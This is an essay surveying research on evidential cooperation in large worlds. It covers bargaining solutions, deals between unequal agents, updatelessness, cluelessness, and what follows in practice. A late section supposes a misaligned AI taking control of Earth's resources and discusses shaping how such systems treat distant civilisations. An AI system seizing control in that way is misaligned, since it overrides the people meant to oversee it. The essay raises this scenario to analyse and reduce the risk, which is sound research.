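Harsanyi suggested giving everyone equal weight. You might choose this if you didn't yet know which agent you would be, but it only makes sense if the utility functions have a common scale. You can infer from an agent's choices how much more it likes one thing than another, but not whether its utilities should run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100.

In the cake example, let *s* and *v* be the amounts of strawberry and vanilla cake a player receives. On the scale used so far, the players' utilities are *s* + 2*v*, 4*s* + *v* and *s* + *v*. Multiplying one of these by a positive number doesn't change what that player would choose alone, but it can change which division maximises the sum of utilities.

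| Utility functions added together | Who gets the strawberry | Who gets the vanilla |
|---|---|---|
| *s* + 2*v*, 4*s* + *v*, *s* + *v* | Player 2 | Player 1 |
| Player 2's multiplied by 100 | Player 2 | Player 2 |
| Player 3's multiplied by 5 | Player 3 | Player 3 |

In every row, at least one player ends up with no cake at all and would have done better to refuse.

One way to fix the scale is to set each agent's worst possible outcome to 0 and its best to 1. The most that players 1, 2 and 3 could get from all six cakes is 10, 12 and 6 units, so we divide their utilities by those numbers. A vanilla cake is then worth 0.2 to player 1 and about 0.17 to player 3, and a strawberry cake is worth most to player 2, so player 3 again gets nothing.

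Oesterheld gives other cases in which this method is unfair. If a beggar and a millionaire give equal weight to each other's preferences, the millionaire spends half her fortune on the beggar's preferences and gets almost nothing in return. Or suppose one agent cares mostly about an outcome that is rarely possible, while another sorts all outcomes into good and bad. In nearly every decision, only the second agent's utility can change by much, so the compromise nearly always serves that agent.

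Oesterheld thinks it more promising to give every utility function the same variance, a measure of how widely its values are spread. Under certain assumptions, this gives all the agents equal voting power. Treutlein objects that it can still leave someone worse off. In Treutlein's example, two players get 0 each if they serve only themselves. Player 1 can give up 1 unit to provide player 2 with 3, but player 2's only alternative to serving themselves hurts both players. The two utility functions have the same variance over the four possible outcomes, so they are weighted equally under this method, and player 1 makes the gift and ends up at −1. The players should make no deal, since player 2 has nothing to offer, but a sum of normalised utilities can't reflect that.

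Oesterheld acknowledges that no set of weights reliably benefits all three players in the cake example. Usually one player has the highest weighted utility for strawberry and one has the highest for vanilla, which leaves somebody with nothing. The exception is when weighted utilities are tied. With weights of 2, 1 and 4, for example, players 2 and 3 tie for the strawberry and players 1 and 3 tie for the vanilla. The last three divisions in the earlier table then all score 24, the highest possible total. But giving all six cakes to player 3 also scores 24, so the weights allow a fair division but don't single it out.

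### Bargaining without talking

Treutlein proposes choosing the outcome directly, using the theory of bargaining. The first step is to decide what each agent would get without a deal, which is known as the disagreement point. For the cakes, this is 3, 3 and 1. The Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, is the outcome that maximises the product of everyone's gains:

(*u*₁ − 3)(*u*₂ − 3)(*u*₃ − 1).

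For the cakes, the best division gives player 1 about 2.4 vanilla cakes and player 2 about 1.7 strawberry cakes. Player 3 gets the remaining 0.3 strawberry and 1.6 vanilla. The players' utilities rise from 3, 3 and 1 to about 4.8, 6.7 and 1.9. Multiplying player 2's utilities by 100 makes the product 100 times as large for every division, so the best division stays the same.

The Nash bargaining solution is the only one that meets five conditions. No alternative would make one player better off without making another worse off, and nobody does worse than they would without an agreement. The solution doesn't depend on the scale of anyone's utilities or on how we number the players. It also doesn't change when we remove options that weren't selected.

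Distant agents have to choose the same solution, not just one that meets sensible conditions. Treutlein hopes that the solution could be a focal point, an option that people settle on without communicating because it stands out. Oesterheld adapts a puzzle of Hofstadter's that shows how much a focal point can help. Twenty people each receive a letter offering a billion dollars if they reply, but the prizes are paid only if exactly five people do. If the letters are identical, the best they can do is to each reply with a probability of one in four, which succeeds about 20% of the time. If the letters are numbered from 1 to 20, "numbers 1 to 5 should reply" is an obvious rule, and they can succeed every time by following it.

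The Nash solution stands out less than the numbers 1 to 5. Its best-known rival, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each agent the same fraction of the largest gain it could get. Treutlein compares them in a case where three players divide a surplus of 1 unit and two of the players have identical values. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives those two half the surplus between them, as if they were one person, while Nash gives them two thirds. Treutlein prefers Nash partly for this reason and partly because searches on Google Scholar found more than ten times as many papers about it. The number of papers is weak evidence of what aliens would choose, because Nash's solution came first and Nash is more famous, as Treutlein admits. The argument that distant agents would converge on the Nash solution is a judgement about psychology, and none of the theorems support it.

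Even agents who choose the same division might not know who should send what. Player 3 could send two thirds of a strawberry cake to player 2 and keep the rest, while player 1 sends all of hers to player 2. Or player 1 could send a third of hers to player 3, who would send a whole one to player 2. If the players follow different plans, they won't get the division they chose. Treutlein proves that this can't happen if values add up across regions and the limit on what the agents can jointly achieve is curved, with no flat stretches. In the cake example, the limit has flat stretches because each player's utility is linear.

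### What the equilibrium results establish

Treutlein's proof that some plans are self-supporting covers the Nash bargaining solution, as long as its disagreement point is everyone serving themselves. Such a plan is a dependency equilibrium, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. Each agent's best choice is to do its part, given what it believes that choice indicates about the others.

The result is weaker than it may sound, because the proof chooses the beliefs to fit the plan. Under these beliefs, any departure from the plan, however small, is evidence that everyone else will serve only themselves. Player 1 would have to expect to receive no cake if she sent slightly too little. The theorem shows that such beliefs are consistent but gives no reason to hold them, and other beliefs would support any of the four divisions in the table equally well.

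Treutlein also extends the Nash solution to agents who don't know one another's values or options. It still maximises a product of gains, but common types of agent count for more. In one example, three quarters of agents belong to one type and the rest to another. Both types have the same abilities, and doing twice as much good takes four times the resources. If every agent serves only its own values, the common type gets 0.75 units and the rare type 0.25. Under the Nash solution they get about 0.92 and 0.39, gains of 23% and 56%. The rare type gains proportionally more because it has more potential helpers.

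This model assumes a finite number of agents who start with the same probabilities for every type. Their beliefs differ only because each has learned its own type, and they all know that these assumptions hold for everyone. Treutlein calls these assumptions unrealistic for ECL, at least among humans, and is unsure how far cooperation would break down without them. The agents must also be able to bind themselves to the compromise, or at least never learn anything that would make them want to change it.

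### Deals that both sides can accept

Finnveden asks the narrower question of whether two unequal agents can find any deal that benefits both. Suppose Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can transfer any amount to Alice. Each believes that following a fair procedure for finding a deal makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it too.

If Bob transfers *t* dollars under the deal, Alice expects to gain 0.5*t* − 1, which is positive if *t* is more than $2. Bob expects to gain 0.5 × 5 − *t*, which is positive if *t* is less than $2.50. Any transfer between those amounts is acceptable to both. Finnveden suggests $2.33, because each then expects to gain about 17 cents.

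More generally, let *l* be what an agent gives up and *g* what it receives from the other, and let c_AB be the influence that Alice believes she has over Bob. If either of them can increase or reduce their help in proportion to its cost, a deal exists when

c_AB × c_BA × (*g*_A × *g*_B)/(*l*_A × *l*_B) > 1.

For Alice and Bob, the left side is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 = 1.25. The formula divides each agent's gain by its own loss, so the result doesn't depend on how we scale either agent's utility. We can therefore decide whether a deal is possible without choosing a scale, but choosing a fair deal still requires some way to compare the agents' gains. Alice and Bob could compare theirs in dollars.

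In a large world, we also have to count what like-minded agents give up. Suppose Alice wants paperclips and can make either one paperclip or six staples for $6. Bob wants staples, and for $6 he can make one of either. Each has an influence of only 0.1 over the other. The left side is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.06, so the two of them alone have no deal. Now suppose there are a great many agents like Alice and a great many like Bob, and each has an influence of 0.2 over others of its own kind. The condition becomes

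(c_AB × c_BA)/(c_AA × c_BB) × (*g*_A × *g*_B)/(*l*_A × *l*_B) > 1,

and the left side is (0.1 × 0.1)/(0.2 × 0.2) × 6 = 1.5. A deal is now possible.

If the two groups are equally large, the deal works when each staple-maker gives up between two and three staples for every paperclip that each paperclip-maker gives up. If there are ten times as many paperclip-makers, each staple-maker has to give up between 20 and 30 staples. The group sizes affect the terms but not whether a deal exists, so they don't appear in the formula. Both groups still have to know the sizes, and Finnveden points out that they may disagree about them, because each agent may take its own existence as evidence that its kind is common.

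DiGiovanni's argument that agents are much more correlated with those who share their values also greatly affects the formula's result, because the ratio of influences counts once for each side. If each group had only a twentieth as much influence over the other as over itself, the product of the two groups' advantages in helping each other would have to exceed 400.

### Leaving someone out

A deal that benefits everyone can still fail if some of the agents would do better without the others. In one of Treutlein's examples, three players get 3 units each if they act only for themselves. Players 1 and 2 can help each other while giving up little, and they get 5 each if they cooperate as a pair. Both can also help player 3 while giving up fairly little, but player 3 can do little for them. The Nash solution for all three gives players 1 and 2 about 4.3 each and player 3 about 5.7. Player 3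 gains the most despite contributing the least, and players 1 and 2 would do better cooperating only with each other.

A plan is stable if no group could guarantee all its members more by leaving. In this example, giving players 1 and 2 five units each and player 3 three units is stable. Treutlein proves that a stable plan always exists if values add up across regions. The proof assumes that a group planning to leave expects the worst from the remaining agents, short of outright threats. The remaining agents may form any groups and adopt any plan that isn't wasteful for the group adopting it.

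However, a stable plan may leave someone worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Finnveden describes a game in which Ida, Jon and Kim each have a button. Ida's takes $1 each from her and Kim and gives Jon $3. Jon's takes $1 each from him and Kim and gives Ida $3. Kim's takes $1 from her and gives Ida and Jon $1 each. If only Ida and Jon press, they gain $2 each and Kim loses $2. If all three press, Ida and Jon gain $3 each and Kim loses $3.

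The players can transfer money, but Kim would need $3 to break even, and Ida and Jon would each do better without her if they gave up more than $1. Kim may still have a reason to press her button if doing so is evidence that they will compensate her, since losing $1.50 is better than losing $2. But she would much prefer that nobody cooperated.

This makes it harder to choose a disagreement point. If the default is that everyone serves themselves, Kim must get at least $0, which no stable plan can provide. Treutlein suggests using what each agent could get if the others, without making threats, formed whatever groups were worst for it. A stable solution then always exists, but agents like Kim start from a weak position.

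Allowing threats could make the terms worse still. In another of Treutlein's examples, both players get 3 units by serving themselves. If each can threaten to harm the other unless they reach a deal, the resulting bargain gives one player 5.5 units and the other only 2.75. Treutlein thinks threats should matter even less for ECL than for ordinary bargaining, but treats the choice of disagreement point as an open problem.

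### Help that nobody returns

The agents in these deals have something to offer one another, but you may also have reason to help agents who can never do anything for you, as in Luca's case. Oesterheld illustrates this with the donation ladder, in which many players stand in a line without knowing their positions. Each can either take $2 or give the next player $5. Players can't repay whoever helps them, and nobody can help the first player.

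In a line of 100 players who all choose alike, you should expect $2 if you take the money. If you give, there is a 99% chance that a player stands before you and gives you $5, so you should expect $4.95. Your choice never affects anyone before you in the line, so repeating the game wouldn't let the players reward one another. But your giving is evidence that the player before you gives too, and that is enough reason to give.

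Now suppose that the players know their positions. The first player knows that nobody will give her anything, so she takes the $2. The second player realises this and does the same, as does each player after that. Everyone gets $2. The first player is $2 better off than if they had all given, and each of the others is $3 worse off.

Oesterheld suggests that players further down might do better not to think this through. If the 42nd player assumes that the 41st is in much the same position and will make the same choice, giving still looks worthwhile. This is a fragile basis for cooperation, because anyone who has followed the argument can't easily forget it, and highly intelligent agents would be especially likely to notice it.

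The ladder resembles a hierarchy of power. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a civilisation discovers a much weaker one, and advisers recommend that their leader destroy it and take its resources. The leader has a reason to refuse if there may be stronger civilisations that reason similarly, because her decision to spare the weaker civilisation is evidence that they will spare hers. Oesterheld adds that civilisations might conceal themselves partly to keep everyone ignorant of who is strongest. A civilisation that knew it was the strongest would not have this reason for restraint.

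A powerful agent might still practise ECL, since equally powerful civilisations with other values may exist beyond its reach, but it could cooperate only with those and ignore everyone weaker. Oesterheld thinks it is safe to exclude only agents who don't cooperate for ECL reasons, because no cooperator can lose by that rule. He warns that agents who exclude others may be excluded in turn, but that gives an agent little reason to include others if it is sure it needs nothing from them.

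### Agreeing before anyone knows their position

Oesterheld again proposes updatelessness as the remedy. Before learning their positions, all the players on the ladder would have chosen to give. An updateless first player therefore gives too, and the players after her have no reason to stop.

The same idea can settle the weights in a compromise. Oesterheld imagines two agents who will each receive controls for a distant cake machine tomorrow. Agent 1 likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. The machine makes only one flavour, and neither agent knows today which one it is. Each agent will be able to send either some cake to itself or 20% more to the other.

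Today their situations are symmetrical, so they give each other's utilities equal weight. Tomorrow they learn that the machine makes vanilla. Under equal weights, agent 1 should send 1.2 cakes to agent 2, who likes them twice as much, and agent 2 should keep its own cake, which leaves agent 1 with nothing. If they chose new weights then, they could count agent 1's utility double, and each would send cake to the other. The table assumes that an agent can send itself exactly one cake.

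| | Agent 1, if vanilla | Agent 2, if vanilla | Each agent's expectation before knowing the flavour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps its own cake | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| They set weights after learning the flavour | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| They set weights before learning the flavour | 0 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

Both agents should therefore want to commit to equal weights today, although one of them will regret it. Oesterheld thinks the weights for ECL are unlikely to shift much, because an agent would need to know a lot about the whole multiverse to tell which values a compromise favoured. If a discovery would shift the weights, he thinks cooperators should become updateless before making it.

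The remedy is much less convincing for an agent that has already learned its position. If agent 1 first hears of the idea after the machine has started making vanilla, it has to give up its cake for the sake of a strawberry machine that doesn't exist. Likewise, the first player in the ladder gives up $2 and gets nothing. DiGiovanni's objection to paying after the coin toss applies here too. Treutlein says that even updateless agents start with some beliefs, and that they will refuse a compromise if those beliefs lead them to expect a loss from it.

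The terms depend on how much knowledge an agent is willing to set aside. If the millionaire reasons as though she didn't know whether she would be rich or poor, she may accept terms that give her values and the beggar's equal weight. If she sets aside only what she learns from now on, she will want terms that reflect her wealth. Oesterheld's main argument for updatelessness supports only the second approach.

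Humans have less to lose from updatelessness than most agents, since we are probably far from the most powerful and know very little about how powerful others are. But to get help from much stronger agents, we may need them to be updateless about their own strength, and many of them may have learned how strong they are before they considered whether to be updateless.

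## Choosing what to do with little knowledge of distant values

Suppose a woman who works to reduce suffering accepts the argument so far. She should then give some weight to what distant cooperators value, but she can't ask them, and on most questions she has no evidence of their views. Oesterheld thinks it impractical to use ECL to decide how to vote on mass surveillance, abortion or the death penalty. He argues that she can still learn enough about distant values to change some of her priorities, and that a few useful actions require almost no such knowledge.

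### Inferring what distant agents want

Evidence about distant values can come from people on Earth, especially those who accept this kind of reasoning, and from the processes that produce values, such as biological and cultural evolution. Human values may be peculiar to humans, and nobody can predict from evolutionary theory alone what a species will care about. Oesterheld therefore suggests starting with a value that humans hold and asking whether evolution would tend to produce it elsewhere. Few aliens will care about the Bible or the United States, but many probably care about the wishes of some other agents, because social creatures do well by helping those who can help them back.

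The woman needs to know what distant agents want for faraway societies such as ours. Oesterheld describes research by Bain and colleagues, who asked people what society would be like in 2050 if, for example, cannabis were legal or more people were atheists. Participants predicted changes in crime, technology, wealth and character, but only predictions that people would become more caring and moral reliably went with support for a policy today. If distant cooperators are similar, they may care more about our kindness than our wealth. Oesterheld treats this as an illustration, since participants may have taken kindness as a sign of general welfare, and results in social psychology often fail to replicate.

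Cooperators may also differ from the rest of their species. In surveys of LessWrong, the online forum where people developed much of the decision theory behind ECL, one-boxers outnumbered two-boxers by about ten to one. Members were mostly liberal and unusually concerned about animals, and many were consequentialists. Among professional philosophers, however, answers to Newcomb's problem barely correlated with anything else. The strongest correlation Oesterheld reports is 0.15, with philosophers describing their work as Wittgensteinian.

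The first people to take up an idea are often atypical. Someone who surveyed computer users in 1970 would have learned little about computer users today. But some of the reasons early adopters are atypical might apply on other planets too. Agents whose values are unusual where they live have more to gain from cooperation, and agents who enjoy abstract argument take up ECL more easily. Many cooperators, though, may be AI systems or digital copies of brains rather than evolved beings. Civilisations that destroy themselves early should count for less, because they shape less of the universe.

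From all this, the woman might guess that many cooperators dislike suffering and want others to behave kindly, and that they want many other things she can't list.

### When a near miss is worthless

How much good she can do with a rough guess depends partly on how fragile distant values are. Suppose serving some alien value means getting 30 details right, and she has a 90% chance of getting each one right. She will get all 30 right only about 4% of the time. If every detail is indispensable, as in Yudkowsky's example of a future without boredom, her help is worth on average about 4% of what she intended. If each detail adds value independently, her help is worth on average 90% of what she intended.

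If values form clusters, the benefit of each act of help also becomes more variable, though its expected benefit need not fall. Suppose values lie along a line 100 units long, and an act of help benefits every cooperator within 1 unit of its target. If cooperators' values are spread evenly, an act aimed at random benefits about 2% of them. If their values instead sit in ten tight clusters of equal size, about four acts in five benefit nobody and the fifth benefits 10%, so the average is still 2%. Many helpers who guess independently would hit some of the clusters, but helpers who reason alike could all make the same mistake and miss.

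Oesterheld gives a reason to expect fewer gaps between value systems than we see on Earth. Few people here combine the morals of the Bible with those of the Quran, but this is partly an accident of history. The Bible's writers could have told their readers to fast during Ramadan, and in a large enough universe some similar writers did. He also expects values about faraway societies to be less fragile, because people who think about distant things focus more on their main features than on the details.

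Agents may also agree more about what to avoid than about what to create. Some people want a future of concentrated pleasure and others want one with varied human societies, but nearly all think war, premature death and extinction are bad. Preventing disasters therefore takes less knowledge of distant values than designing an ideal society.

### Whether ignorance should leave priorities unchanged

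Jim Buhler thinks a person in the woman's position should assume that ECL changes nothing until she has good evidence that it does. One reason is his argument that correlated agents with other values are unlikely to be typical. Another is that there are many more ways to serve a value nobody holds than one somebody does, so a poor guess will probably make her a "sucker". He quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who suspects that any such efforts made with our current understanding will look misguided in hindsight, even if the decision theory is right.

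Oesterheld replies that we don't know how common our own values are either. Under ECL, the woman should pursue a compromise among different values, of which hers is only one. She could justify ignoring the others if she had grown up on a planet where everybody shared her values, since she would have no evidence that anyone held different ones. On Earth she can see that other values are about as common as hers, and she has no reason to think that hers is more common elsewhere.

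This is a good answer to someone who thinks that uncertainty about other values is enough reason to favour her own. But she also knows her own values in detail, which gives them another advantage. If she has only a 4% chance of getting a fragile alien value right, help that would have been 100 times as efficient as serving herself is only four times as efficient in expectation. If her influence over strangers is small enough relative to her influence over like-minded agents, she should then keep to her own aims, however rare they are.

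DiGiovanni has since developed a more general objection, which *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* (2026) discusses. He holds that to prefer one act to another for the good of everyone, you need some reason to expect that an ideally informed version of yourself would assign the preferred act a higher expected value. He thinks our understanding of consequences across the cosmos is too coarse to support any such expectation, a problem philosophers call cluelessness.

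Suppose the woman campaigns for kindness and estimates that this is worth between 5 and 10 units by the distant values she can think of. It might be worth anything from −100 to 100 units by values she has never conceived of, and she has no basis for picking a number in that range. The total is then between −95 and 110. DiGiovanni says that not knowing the direction of the unknown effects doesn't justify assuming that they cancel out exactly. On his view, she has no reason of this kind to serve either the compromise or her own universe-wide values.

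Nguyen and Aldred answer that cluelessness is a problem for everyone. If acausal influence is real, then a decision to improve the lives of farm animals is also evidence about what unknown agents do, whether or not anyone thinks about it. This is a fair answer to someone who raises cluelessness against ECL alone, but it does not answer DiGiovanni, who applies his conclusion to all impartial altruism and would leave people to act on other grounds, such as honesty and compassion.

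Cluelessness also weakens the Evidentialist's Wager. Suppose the woman has a 90% credence in CDT, under which an act is worth 20 units, and a 10% credence in EDT, under which it is worth anything from −50 million to 100 million. Weighting by credence gives a range of roughly −5 million to 10 million, so the clear gain under CDT no longer matters. She can't say whether she should act, because of the same high stakes that were supposed to favour ECL.

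### What each kind of action requires

People who think they can make rough estimates have proposed several actions. They differ in how much one has to know about distant values.

| Action | What one needs to know | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a side on a particular law | How distant agents would judge that law | The guess is no better than chance |
| Supporting widely shared concerns | Which concerns most cooperators have in common | Cooperators may care mostly about other things |
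| Encouraging pluralism and reflection | That local values are narrower than the compromise | Debate may harden people's views |
| Avoiding cheap harm to other values | Some values that cooperators probably hold | Others may exploit one's restraint |
| Leaving the decision to successors | That they will know more and be willing to act | They may lose interest or control |
| Shaping how AI systems treat other values | What makes an AI good for many kinds of agent | The work may compete with making AI safe for humans |

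The case for widely shared concerns is much like the one for consensus goods, since one act can serve many cooperators. Oesterheld adds that local attachments, such as Marxism, often have opponents as well as supporters, and it isn't clear whether a compromise among all cooperators would count Marxism's success as good or bad. But an agent who cares only about something no other agent values loses if resources move to shared concerns, so it has no reason to join in.

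Finnveden gives a case where this might change what people work on. Some people think that a good future needs many specifically human things, but that suffering is bad wherever it occurs. Suppose ten times as many distant agents share your view of suffering as share your picture of a good future, but their choices are only half as strongly correlated with yours. ECL would then make work against suffering five times as valuable as before, relative to work toward the future you want. Both numbers are hypothetical, and Finnveden says he has thought less about this than about his other suggestions.

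Pluralism could push the woman the other way. She cares only about suffering, while most cooperators presumably care about other things too. Oesterheld, who is mainly a utilitarian, thinks ECL gives people like him a reason to encourage a mix of values instead of a single theory. It also gives them a reason not to campaign against what others value. If the woman persuades people to care less about nature and more about suffering, she should expect distant nature lovers to be doing the reverse, which would cancel out her efforts. The exception is a society whose values are far from those of most cooperators, because all the cooperators would want to move it towards the average.

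Encouraging moral reflection takes less knowledge of distant values, because many agents are unsure of their own values. For instance, Oesterheld doesn't know how much the suffering of insects should count, and he would gain if more people thought about the question. But some people favour reflection only because they expect it to lead everyone to their own view, and they can't all be right.

### Learning from the people who disagree with us

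The easiest distant values to serve may be those that other humans hold. Finnveden points out that we know evolved minds sometimes come to hold these values, and that we can ask the people who hold them what they want. The woman would help these people because doing so is evidence about distant agents, even if the people she helps never return the favour.

Finnveden's main example concerns two groups of people who want to improve the very long-term future. One group tries to bring about as much good as possible, while the other tries to prevent the worst outcomes, usually by reducing suffering. He thinks members of each group should help the other when they give up little by doing so, choose their work more by what they are good at, and avoid projects that help their own side a little and hurt the other a lot. He guesses that his decisions are at least 10% as much evidence about what people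 with other values will do as about what people who share his values will do, so he should care about those other values at least 10% as much as about his own.

If the woman weights the other side's losses at 10%, she should give up a project that would gain her side 5 units and make the other side lose 100, because that loss counts as 10. She could go ahead if the other side would lose only 20, which counts as 2. The weight is a guess, but she can apply it without knowing anything about aliens beyond what these two groups show.

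She could also help people with different values cooperate with one another. In Oesterheld's example, two groups are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 units if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Suppose the woman belongs to neither group but believes that both sets of values are equally common among cooperators. She should then care about the total, which is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does, so she should encourage each group to cooperate, whatever the other does.

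If she belongs to one of the groups, she should cooperate in a single game, because this always raises the total by 1. In repeated games, however, if she cooperates every time, the other group gets 3 units by defecting and only 2 by cooperating, so it will defect, and the total will stay at 3 instead of rising to 4. Oesterheld thinks she may need to punish defection to some extent. Practising ECL therefore doesn't commit her to letting others take advantage of her.

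### Leaving the decision to better-informed successors

Future people and AI systems will probably know much more than we do about which values exist. They may also be deciding what to do with large parts of the universe. Finnveden would leave most questions about distant values to them and focus for now on whether they will be wise enough to answer those questions well.

Waiting to learn more could make sense even for someone troubled by cluelessness. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* compares committing to an act now with learning more and then choosing between that act and an alternative. The original act will still be available later, so whatever you choose then will be at least as good as that act by the standards of your better-informed self. That gives you a reason to wait even though you don't know what you will learn.

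The argument assumes that waiting removes no options and has no large effects of its own. The essay accepts that the argument justifies few actual decisions, and both assumptions are doubtful here. Successors with no interest in distant values could come to power. DiGiovanni also argues that our control over efforts to preserve options is too imprecise for us to know that they help.

One way to prepare successors would be to program an AI to pursue an estimate of the compromise directly. Oesterheld prefers to make sure that the AI reasons well about decisions and let it work out whether to cooperate. If ECL is a mistake, an AI with the compromise built in would waste resources on strangers' values, while one that reasoned for itself could stop if it discovered the mistake or found that there were no distant agents. Its makers would still have to give it good values, because each cooperator's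 original values affect the compromise, so an AI that wanted paperclips would shift the compromise toward paperclips.

Learning more has a drawback, because an evidentialist loses influence over whatever she finds out. Finnveden suggests it might be better to keep early AI systems from thinking about these subjects until they and we are more competent.

### How AI systems treat distant civilisations

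Finnveden calls an AI misaligned if its values are very different from those its makers intended. If such a system took control of Earth's resources, it might later meet alien civilisations, or make decisions that matter to ones it could never meet. People might be able to make these interactions go better even if they failed to give the AI human values. For example, they could try to avoid building systems that are spiteful, unwilling to compromise, or prone to making rash early commitments to gain a bargaining advantage.

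Finnveden estimates that ECL makes this kind of work 1.5 to 10 times as important as it would otherwise be. It comes from his formula for the value of helping a random civilisation, *f* + (1 − *f*) × c_d/c_s, where *f* is the overlap in values. Here he counts only evolved civilisations with universe-wide values. Dividing by *f*, the value without ECL, gives the multiplier:

1 + ((1 − *f*)/*f*) × c_d/c_s.

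He estimates *f* by giving himself a one-third chance of ending up with fairly simple values, such as wanting as much pleasure as possible, and supposing that a third of civilisations would share them. He gives himself a two-thirds chance of ending up with complex values that depend on the details of human history, in which case he would value benefits to other civilisations at 10% of benefits to his own. The average is 1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 10%, or about 18%. The table shows how the multiplier changes with *f* and with the ratio of influences, which he puts at one third.

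| Overlap in values | c_d/c_s = 1/10 | c_d/c_s = 1/3 | c_d/c_s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (simple values) | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 18% (Finnveden's average) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| 10% (complex values) | 1.9 | 4 | 10 |
| 4% | 3.4 | 9 | 25 |

The low end of his range, a multiplier of 1.5, can be reached with the overlap *f* still at 18% if the ratio is about one ninth. The multiplier can't exceed 1/*f* unless your influence over strangers is greater than over like-minded agents, so reaching the high end of 10 requires lowering the overlap to 10% or less. With the ratio kept at one third, an overlap of 40% gives 1.5 and one of just under 4% gives 10. The top of the range therefore depends mainly on how little you cared about other civilisations to begin with.

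A high multiplier doesn't mean that the work is especially valuable. If c_d/c_s is one third, someone with a 40% overlap should value a benefit to a random civilisation at 0.6 of an equal benefit to her own values. Someone with a 4% overlap should value it at only 0.36, even though ECL multiplies her valuation by far more. So for people who care little about aliens, the case for this work depends almost entirely on c_d/c_s, which nobody knows how to measure.

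The estimate also covers only how much to care about the results, not whether anyone can make a misaligned AI more cooperative or what resources that would take. It leaves out distant AI systems with their own values. Finnveden thinks including them would at most double the value of the work, because their minds and choices are probably less like ours.

Finnveden expects ECL to have less effect on efforts to prevent human extinction. If humanity died out for reasons unrelated to AI, aliens might settle some of the space we would have used, and ECL gives us some reason to value what they would do with it. But he guesses that aliens would never reach about a third of that space, and that there is a one-third chance that intelligence would not evolve again on Earth. Even for someone who valued alien aims as highly as human ones, about a ninth of the total value would then be lost because space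 was left empty. Finnveden would be surprised if ECL justified giving random alien values more than half the weight of our own, so he thinks that preventing extinction keeps at least half its importance.

### Acting early or waiting

Nguyen and Aldred argue that some of this work is urgent. If a misaligned AI takes over, we may lose the chance to affect whether it cooperates with distant agents. Even if people keep control of AI, those in charge might not want it to consider ECL, or might build a system that reasons badly about unfamiliar questions. The case for acting early is weaker if future people and AI systems will all reach the same conclusions about decision theory whatever we do now.

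They also think that preparing AI systems to cooperate is itself cooperative. Our sincere attempt would be evidence that similar civilisations are trying too, and we benefit from those that succeed even if we fail. But they accept that this work could compete with efforts to make AI systems share human values. Forethought also tentatively favours encouraging ECL, because of what it could add to Forethought's consensus goods.

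Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, thinks that given the number of open problems and the pace of research, people are unlikely to soon find a decision theory they could safely build into an AI that makes highly consequential choices. Dai thinks it would be better to make AI systems good at philosophy and let them solve the problem first.

Nguyen agrees with much of this and is not excited about the existing ideas for action, though better ones might appear. One suggestion is to test how AI systems' views on decision theory change with their training, so that an accident of training doesn't settle the question. Another is to make it more likely that a misaligned AI's values have diminishing returns, so that it would gain more from sharing. Neither Dai's proposal nor Nguyen's tests require people to decide in advance that ECL is right, so the two work well together.

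Much of the research began at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) and its predecessor, the Foundational Research Institute. CLR writes in its *Overview* of the subject that ECL "is not currently one of our research priorities". Its list of publications has headings for 2017 and 2018, then none until 2023. CLR gives no reason for the change, so the change isn't evidence that the argument is wrong. But it does mean that anyone deciding whether to act on ECL can't count on steady research to answer the open questions soon.

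### Signs of misuse

Since nobody can check what distant agents want, people can easily use ECL to justify what they already wanted to do. Oesterheld calls this "superrationalizing". For example, he thinks many environmentalists would see nature differently if they knew more about how much wild animals suffer, so he could be tempted to conclude that destroying habitats would do them a favour. But an environmentalist could equally conclude that Oesterheld would love nature if he spent more time in it, and then spread wildlife to other planets on his behalf. Oesterheld wouldn't want that, so he shouldn't treat other people's values that way either.

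It is sometimes reasonable to act against other people's stated wishes. If a thirsty woman asks for a glass of water and doesn't know that someone has poisoned it, you should refuse, because she would almost certainly agree if she knew the facts. But a helper who expects the beneficiaries to object even after hearing the argument is probably serving his own values.

Another warning sign is that no plausible agent would want the help being proposed. Nguyen and Aldred give the example of agents who want lots of green triangles here because they find them funny. If such agents met the conditions for cooperation, ECL would give us a reason to make triangles. But in a large enough universe, somebody wants almost anything, and somebody else probably wants the opposite. Anyone proposing to make triangles should be able to explain why many cooperators would want them, for instance because evolution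 tends to produce that taste or because many humans have it.

People should be most suspicious when someone uses distant benefits to excuse harm here. Oesterheld considers the argument that nuclear war might make survivors more tolerant of violence, so if enough distant agents approved of such societies, cooperators should sabotage peace between nuclear powers. He doesn't find this plausible, because it depends on too many doubtful assumptions. For example, survivors might just as well become more compassionate. The argument would trade real deaths for a benefit that depends on a chain of guesses about strangers, most of whom probably think war is bad too. Starting a war for the sake of distant values would also give a person evidence that similar reasoners elsewhere were doing the same to people she cares about.
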